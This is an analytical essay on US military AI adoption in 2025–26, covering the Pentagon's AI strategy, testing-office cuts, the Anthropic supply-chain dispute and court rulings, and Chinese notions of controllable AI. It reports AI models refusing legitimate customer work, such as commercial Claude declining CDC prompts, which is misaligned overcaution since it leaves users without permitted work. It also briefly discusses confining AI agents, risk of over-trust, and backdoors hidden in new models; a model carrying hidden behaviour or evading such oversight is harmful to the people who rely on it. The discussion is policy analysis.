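The Trump administration applied similar reasoning to defence in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that frontier models are unpredictable, which makes them hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". According to the plan, breakthroughs in interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), control, and robustness against attack would let the country use AI more fully in national security. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

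The same document urges the Pentagon to "aggressively adopt" AI. It recommends a list of tasks to automate and a permanent switch to the AI version as quickly as practicable once automation succeeds. The White House evidently did not think adoption had to wait for the research. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* points out that the plan recommends actions rather than ordering them.

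DARPA runs its AI Forge programme with the National Science Foundation and the government's centre for AI standards. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), appeared in June. One research problem it lists is how to build a model that recognises the limits of its competence and asks a person for guidance when the stakes are high. Another is how to confine an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, when checking every action would slow it down too much. DARPA suggests that people might approve only the high-stakes actions in advance and audit the rest later.

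DARPA writes that private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This makes InstructGPT a limited precedent. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to build a chatbot that followed instructions because customers paid for it, but few customers will pay for an agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without leaking information.

On the programme's web page, *AI Forge*, DARPA presents it as a hypothesis that such research can accelerate adoption. At first, DARPA had little to test this with. It told universities to expect awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. Nearly 130 responses came in, and the NSF announced that the forum for running the projects would launch in summer 2026. In late August, GovSignals, which runs the programme's online portal, listed 129 participating institutions on the portal's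 *About AI Forge* page, but no active projects or published outcomes. The portal later showed a second round of research problems, including how to justify relying on a system for a given mission when conditions change.

AI Forge, the main research programme the Action Plan had asked for, was not yet running any projects 13 months after the plan. It therefore cannot have caused the very rapid growth in military use of AI during those months. The companies' own work on steerability may have caused it, because the models of 2026 follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, and office workers who get useful answers will keep using the models.

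The evidence would be stronger if an armed force had held back a weapon because it was not controllable enough, then deployed it once engineers had fixed the problem. The US Navy's drone boats are close to such a case. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat made by Saronic had stalled during a test off California, and that a second drone boat had hit it and vaulted over its deck. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the software that steered such boats. In June 2026 Defense One reported that a Navy drone boat had rescued a downed helicopter crew at sea, apparently for the first time. The Navy had clearly not given up on the boats, but it could have fixed the software, changed supplier or tolerated more collisions, and only the first would be an example of better control leading to deployment.

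### The strategy of January 2026

The case that competition lowers the bar has a document behind it. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He set up seven projects:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
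- Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry builds faster simulations, so that US forces stay ahead of enemies who also use AI.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is meant to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memo doesn't explain.
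- GenAI.mil puts commercial AI models in the hands of three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents works out how to build AI agents for office work quickly and securely.

Each project had a single leader, monthly progress reports and six months to deliver a first demonstration. Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast the projects deployed systems, and to rank a longer list of AI work by speed and impact. Continued funding for AI efforts would depend largely on their usage and effect on missions. He also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

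A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security authorisations. Congress requires some operational testing by law, so the board cannot waive it. But Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the memo, read literally, would let the board waive parts of it, though Hegseth doesn't mention the directive.

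In the memo's most quoted line, Hegseth says the risks of delay outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". CNAS and others take this to mean the alignment of AI systems, the natural reading in a document about AI. But Hegseth never defines the word, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "align" to mean making one policy consistent with another. The line is weaker evidence than the orders around it, which set measures for speed, usage and mission impact but none specifically for how often a system errs or how quickly a person can stop it.

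In the rule's terms, Hegseth was claiming that W is large and negative, but he gave no estimate of it. He also described the United States as already ahead of its adversaries, so the harm he had in mind was losing that lead. A country that lowers its bar whether it is behind or ahead will seldom find a good time to raise it.

One of Hegseth's orders required AI systems to have interfaces that let another company replace individual components. He wanted the armed forces to be able to upgrade quickly, but the requirement would also make a faulty model easier to remove.

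### What the armed forces actually took up

GenAI.mil produced the most visible results. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that the Pentagon's AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year. In July, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users for that platform alone.

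These numbers are less informative than they look. The platform opened in December 2025, a month before the strategy. The Pentagon mandated its use and embedded experts in units to help people use it, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Logins therefore do not necessarily show that soldiers trust the platform.

Much of the work is also undemanding. Michael said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that AI could take five hours to draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, so the savings could be large. If a draft contains a mistake, someone can correct it before it goes out. Drafting such reports belongs in the first row of the table, where even a mediocre system is good enough and neither control research nor a rival is needed to explain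 its use.

The 30-day rule has been less successful. When GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini, officials promised that other companies' models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both had met a security standard for sensitive unclassified data. That standard covers the computing environment that holds the data, so meeting it doesn't establish that a model will behave as intended. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon kept Claude off the portal.

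Some newer uses carry higher stakes. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a trial, announced in October, of AI to help manage the classification of military secrets. The Pentagon justified the trial by saying that the "dysfunction" of its existing procedures endangers its mission. Here too waiting does harm, but the harm comes from the Pentagon's own paperwork and would exist even without competition from China.

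AI is also spreading closer to the fighting. The Maven Smart System combines surveillance data and helps staff find targets. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own Maven accounts, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026).

American forces used such tools on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in March that AI was helping his staff sift large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions on what to strike. The war started only seven weeks after the strategy, too soon for it to have produced the tools, and Maven grew out of a project that began in 2017. Commanders did rely on AI when delay was harmful, which fits the second route, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a mature product was ready when they needed it.

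### Cuts to the testing office

Testing can stop an army from deploying a system that doesn't work, even though it doesn't fix the system. Suppose the invented targeting system has a 92 per cent chance of working every time and an 8 per cent chance of having a fault that makes it always fail. Deploying it immediately is worth 2 on average. A perfect test would let the army deploy it only if it were sound, which is worth 9.2 on average, minus any loss from the delay. Testing is therefore the better choice if that loss is less than 7.2, and immediate deployment is better if the loss is greater.

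The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end contractor support within seven days. His reason, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), was that redundant work there was affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy "the best systems" rapidly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, enough to pay for about 100 of the $3 million projects in AI Forge.

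Congress asked the GAO to examine the results, and the GAO published its findings on 30 June in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. It oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster acquisition track, and its staff feared that the armed services would use that track to avoid testing.

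According to GAO (2026), the office lost normal access to test data for about two months when the contractors stopped work. Hegseth had also removed nearly all its senior civilians. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites the GAO's finding that these officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders whose weapons it tested.

Then, on 30 July 2026, the office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). This worry is reasonable, though it would apply to much else the Pentagon publishes. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps get serious defects fixed, and Military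 Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to put the reports online.

This evidence doesn't show that the race for military AI caused the cuts. Hegseth made them eight months before the AI strategy, as part of a general drive for savings and speed, and the office tests ships and missiles as well as software. Some programmes left its list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The GAO found a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case of it. But the cuts make it harder for anyone, including the Pentagon, to know p.

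### The argument for speed

Hegseth argued for moving fast in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Buying a system before it is fully proven may waste money or put flawed equipment in the field. But troops who face drone attacks without a defence are also in danger, and more of them can die during the years spent perfecting that defence than would die because of its faults. Cautious officials are less likely to be blamed for a weapon that arrives too late than for one that fails.

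The strategy also treats use in the field as a form of testing. It calls for giving operators AI, gathering their feedback within days and updating it faster than the enemy can adapt. This approach has some merit, because test ranges don't reproduce everything an enemy will do, and a report on a commercial model may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

Critics reply that deploying weapons quickly without scrutiny hides their most serious faults. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Military Times that Congress now has much less information for deciding how to buy new weapons. He expects eliminating funding for the testing office would cost more than it saved.

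Field use exposes frequent, minor faults but often misses rare, deadly ones. If a system fails badly once in 1,000 uses, a unit that uses it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the failure, and will then report in good faith that the system works. Patriot's false alarms in 2003 were rare failures of this kind. Lessons from the field also have to reach someone who can act on them. The Vanguard USA reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is understaffed and unlikely to fill its vacancies while its parent office reorganises.

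The 30-day rule creates a particular problem for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to retest an autonomous weapon after its software changes. If such a weapon ran on a commercial model and took every new release, engineers would have to retest it each time, in far less time than operational testing usually takes. Either the updates would slow down or the tests would become superficial.

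Both sides can accept the same rule and still disagree, because they put different values on W. A country at war may well be right to use a defence that works 60 per cent of the time. For a country at peace, with the lead that Hegseth claims, −40 is much harder to justify, and he doesn't try to justify it in his memo.

### Control or capability

Military buyers clearly want more capable AI. It is hard to tell from their purchases whether they also want AI that they can control better, because a new model usually improves on both counts. A model that follows instructions more closely, for example, is also a more capable assistant. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology goes further, telling Defense News that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He is close to right about reliability but not about governability,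 since an off switch adds nothing to a mission that goes well.

InstructGPT is persuasive because it separated control from capability, comparing a small steerable model with a large one that was harder to steer. The Pentagon could run the same comparison by offering analysts a choice between the strongest model available and a weaker one that flags uncertain answers and stops when told to, then recording which they pick for drafting memos and which for choosing targets.

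Without such a trial, the best evidence is what the Pentagon has given up for control. It gave up Claude, at some loss to itself, rather than accept a supplier's limits on its use of the model. That is strong evidence of a demand for command authority, but the evidence of a demand for governability is weaker. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 calls for controllable AI, and AI Forge has started to consider the problem. However, the January strategy made speed of delivery a primary criterion for buying models and set no comparable criterion for the ability to stop them.

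Based on this evidence, pressure for speed explains the Pentagon's recent conduct better than progress in control does. But the evidence is lopsided, because Hegseth wants memos about speed to be public, while a commander who quietly refuses to use an unreliable system doesn't announce it. Many weapons programmes are also secret, and some may have waited for better control without outsiders knowing.

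### Whether safer systems invite more risk

Even if control research raised p, the number of accidents might not fall. People sometimes respond to safety equipment by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had reacted to compulsory safety features, such as seat belts, by driving more dangerously. He estimated that extra pedestrian deaths cancelled out the lives saved inside cars.

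Later research was more favorable to seat-belt laws. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav concluded in 2003 that the laws had saved lives, and they found no significant sign of more dangerous driving. In a trial in Munich, by contrast, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers saw the drivers with anti-lock brakes taking more risks. One plausible reason is that drivers can feel better brakes working on every wet road, but don't notice any benefit from a seat belt until they crash. Control over AI is probably more like the brakes, because a commander who sees a recall signal work every day will start to rely on it.

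Operators can take more risk by watching a machine less closely. Suppose a machine errs 10 per cent of the time and an alert crew catches six errors in ten, so that errors get through 4 per cent of the time. Engineers then halve the machine's error rate, but the crew sees fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches only one in ten. Errors now get through 4.5 per cent of the time. Hawley saw this danger in Patriot crews. In its experiments, DARPA recognised trust by a pilot attending to another task while an AI flew the aircraft, but a pilot who does this is by definition checking the AI less. DARPA also warns in its research agenda that fluent but false explanations from a model could lead to dangerous over-trust.

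Commanders can also use a safer system more often. If its failure rate falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and they send it on 300 missions instead of 100, failures rise from 10 to 15. With the benefit and loss used for the targeting system, the original 100 missions had a net value of zero and the 300 have a net value of 1,500, so the army benefits. People living under the flight path face five more accidents and may get none of the benefit. Neither the failure rate nor the number of users would show the increase, so an army would have to count the accidents to detect it.

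## Whose instructions a military AI system follows

An AI system that refuses an order leaves a commander in much the same position as one that has broken down. But unlike a breakdown, which is an accident, a refusal may reflect a decision the developer made months earlier about what its model should do. Refusal is therefore a question of command authority. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over that question for most of 2026, and their lawsuits revealed many details of military AI contracts that would normally stay secret.

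### Where a developer can put a limit

A developer can restrict what customers do with its model in three ways. It can train the model to decline certain requests, a tendency the model keeps wherever it runs. It can attach monitoring software that checks how people use the model and perhaps blocks some requests. Or it can write the restriction into the contract and rely on the customer to comply or, failing that, on a court to enforce it.

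Anthropic uses all three for the commercial version of its model, Claude. The limits are looser for Claude Gov, the version it has supplied to national security users since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin set out the differences in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Where the limit sits | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Anthropic's power after delivery of Claude Gov |
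|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Tailored to national security work | None over a model already in use |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene | None |
| Contract | Standard usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Legal remedies only |

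The last column relies on sworn statements by Anthropic executives, which the government did not dispute. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test it before anyone uses it in operations. From then on, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model doesn't change by itself, so to alter its behaviour Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon would decide whether to install it.

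Suppose an analyst asked Claude Gov to build profiles of a million Americans from their phone records. The model might decline because of its training, and Anthropic wouldn't know. If it complied, the monitor might record a high risk score, but only the government could read that score. The contract would forbid this use, but Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak. Anthropic could then go to court or stop supplying new models.

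A model's training can interfere with a customer's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. But a buyer can look for trained refusals in advance by testing the model on the tasks it will face in service, as the Pentagon does with every new Claude model.

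A supplier's strongest source of influence over the Pentagon is its next model. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon has to go back to its suppliers several times a year, and each time a supplier could offer different terms or a model that behaves differently.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, though they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had regarded the two bans as a security risk.

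That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email from December to March. In his AI strategy of 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

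The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive, according to Michael, asked a software supplier about Claude's part in an overseas operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

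Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second.

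Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk and banned military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute authorised a ban that broad.

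The formal designations came on 3 March, under two different laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The main evidence for the designations was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

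### The Pentagon's case for no exceptions

Commanders have to plan around what their equipment will do. An officer preparing to defend a base, for example, may face drones and crewed aircraft that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09 allows the defences to fire without that approval. A contract's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" might not, depending on how it is interpreted, and the officer can't consult a lawyer during the attack. A cautious officer might therefore leave the AI out of the plan, even if the company would not have objected.

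Anthropic's attempts at flexibility did not help. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the exceptions. Lin saw this as an offer to relax the rules, but to a commander it would sound like the company was asking to be consulted during a battle.

The Pentagon also had a democratic argument. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own exceptions, the rules of war for American forces would also vary with the software they used. Writing for the America First Policy Institute,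 a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier this important creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Lawfare published an analysis calling the designation legally flawed, but granted that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

Michael's remaining argument was a technical one, that a supplier might hide an unwanted behaviour in a new model, like the backdoors that IARPA's TrojAI programme looks for. But this applies equally to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

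### Anthropic's case for its two exceptions

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He said he based this judgement on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In terms of the deployment rule, Anthropic was telling its customer that p was too low.

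Anthropic also answered the charge that it wanted a veto, saying it could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and it is hard to find a case in the record where Claude let a soldier down.

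The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

The exceptions have different justifications, however. The one for autonomous warfare depends on reliability, so it should lapse once models are reliable enough. The surveillance exception would still apply no matter how much models improved. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its broader objection was that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records about a person that reveal little by themselves. A model can combine them into a detailed profile within seconds, and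 a more reliable model would do this better. Anthropic's position on surveillance was therefore a political judgement about what a government should be able to do, and the Pentagon had reason to describe it that way.

In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, Anthropic was insisting on limits it couldn't enforce on uses the Pentagon didn't plan, and the Pentagon was rejecting them. The immediate stakes were small, and the dispute was over who would decide how the models could be used in future, when they were better and the Pentagon's plans might have changed.

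Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law, so under an "any lawful use" clause it would limit the use of a supplier's model only for as long as the Pentagon chose to keep the directive. The Pentagon would need the supplier's consent to change a contractual exception, which is why Anthropic values such an exception and the Pentagon wouldn't accept one.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other law, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers only the Pentagon's national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Lin in California, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

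Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, without deciding who was right. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed one company's losses against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Congress had defined a supply chain risk in Section 3252 as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this meant covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also failed to explain, as Congress required, why milder measures would not be enough. One such measure was to stop buying Claude, which Lin stressed the Pentagon remained free to do.

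Lin's findings on access weakened the Pentagon's case most. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but by the summer the government offered no evidence that it could. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it. She found that only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart from other suppliers. She traced this distrust to the company's public criticism and concluded that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against it for protected speech.

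On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, FASCSA is broader than Section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

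The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, such as planting malicious code. The majority held that a company manipulates its product whenever it deliberately shapes what it will do, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought motive was irrelevant under this law.

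The majority and Lin largely considered different kinds of limit. Lin focused on the two exceptions, which were in the contract and which Anthropic could not enforce technically. Katsas focused on training, where a restriction can stop a model from doing something. He wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude so that it failed to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. That fear concerns models not yet delivered, so it is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model already in use.

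The rulings are therefore compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The majority found no causal connection between the two, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Some of the difference may be because Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which are full of insults about the company's politics.

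Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts like the others in the list. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review gives everyday examples, such as a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or one that can send out updates.

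The majority's reading makes some sense from a commander's point of view, because a system that refuses to work leaves the soldier relying on it in trouble, whatever the developer's motives. But the reading is far too broad to be a useful test. All training deliberately shapes what a model does, including the training that makes it follow orders. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, so does training it to stop and ask a person when it is unsure, which DARPA has listed as a research goal. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to designate a supplier for providing what it had asked for. So in practice the outcome depends much more on whether the Pentagon approves of the behaviour than on the statute.

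The judges' questions at the hearing in May suggested the same conclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas was concerned that the model was "still unpredictable" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These are good reasons to be careful with every frontier model, but they don't explain why the Pentagon should replace one with its competitors.

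On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It accused the majority of turning a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Until the court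 acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies can still buy it.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said it had accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but would run them from the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve employees with security clearances. Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

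If OpenAI's account is accurate, it runs both the model and its safety software, so it could in principle interrupt a task, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Michael's memo treated a supplier's power to interfere during operations as a grave danger, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, which may have had more of that power. The Pentagon would not accept a supplier with a contractual right to refuse. These choices fit a concern about command authority much better than a concern about sabotage.

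The terms for Google and xAI are less clear. The Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil only under the "all lawful uses" clause. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are both on the platform, so their makers have very probably accepted the same clause or something close to it. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns also suggests this. Even so, a model trained to be cautious may refuse a lawful request that its maker has agreed by contract to allow.

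Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against a dispute with any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a one in 20 chance of falling out with the Pentagon in a given year. A unit that depends on one supplier has the same chance of losing its model. If it has three interchangeable suppliers whose disputes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in 8,000. But having more suppliers does little for reliability. If all three models learned from similar data, they may all mistake the same ambulance for a troop carrier. The Pentagon would also have to test every release of three models, with a much smaller testing office than it had in 2024.

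Interchangeability is also the difficult part of that calculation, because an agency may want something only one company has, whatever the department has decided. In April, weeks after the designations, Anthropic began offering its new Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive cyber security. News reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was among the first government users. Lin asked why the government would seek help with such work from a company it considered an intolerable risk, and she received no evidence in reply. The NSA's conduct suggests that its demand for the most capable model outweighed the Pentagon's distrust of the supplier, at least in that case.

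### Faster, slower or somewhere else

The ban disrupted work, and contractors that had built Claude into their products began looking for replacements. Trade associations that supported Anthropic in court said some of their members were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue if the measures took full effect.

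The Pentagon's timetable shows how much it relied on Claude. Trump and Hegseth ordered a phase-out lasting up to six months, which the Pentagon would have had little reason to allow if it could easily have replaced the model. The war with Iran started the day after the order. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude during the phase-out while forbidding other contractors to use it.

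The Pentagon's overall use of AI kept growing without Claude, and GenAI.mil's user numbers rose through the spring and summer. The 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ended around 1 September, just as ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform. The timing may be a coincidence, since the platform handles unclassified work and some of what the Pentagon had to replace was classified. The episode seems mainly to have shifted military use to other suppliers, with delays for the units and contractors that had relied most on Claude. Nobody has published figures on how long those delays lasted or what work suffered.

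The government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor may also have made the next contract quicker to sign. Suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that seeks an exception, and a standard clause leaves less to negotiate. The effect will depend partly on the rehearing and partly on whether suppliers give more weight to the designation or to what happened afterwards. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts could not count on such a recovery.

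Suppliers could also become less open about their products. Employees of several AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. A military buyer needs information like Amodei's warning that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons to estimate p, and the developer usually has it first. A supplier with similar doubts about its own model now has a reason not to tell the Pentagon.

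## How China and other states understand controllable AI

A Chinese AI company would find it very hard to publicly refuse the People's Liberation Army (PLA) the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company that resisted could expect little help from the courts. Chinese officials still ask for AI that is "controllable", or *kekong*, which can mean that it works safely and people can stop it, that no foreign supplier can interfere with it, or that it obeys the Communist Party.

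A system can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose a PLA base runs a chatbot on American chips. It answers accurately, stops when told to and never contradicts the Party, but the base depends on a foreign company for replacement parts and software updates. Switching to Chinese chips would end that dependence without making the answers any safer. If the chatbot then gave a soldier an accurate account of the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, it would fail the Party's test of political control even though it was accurate and ran on Chinese chips.

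In the first sense, controllable AI is both reliable and governable. The other two senses concern who has command authority over it. In the second, foreigners must have none, and in the third, only the Party may have it.

### Three demands in Chinese policy

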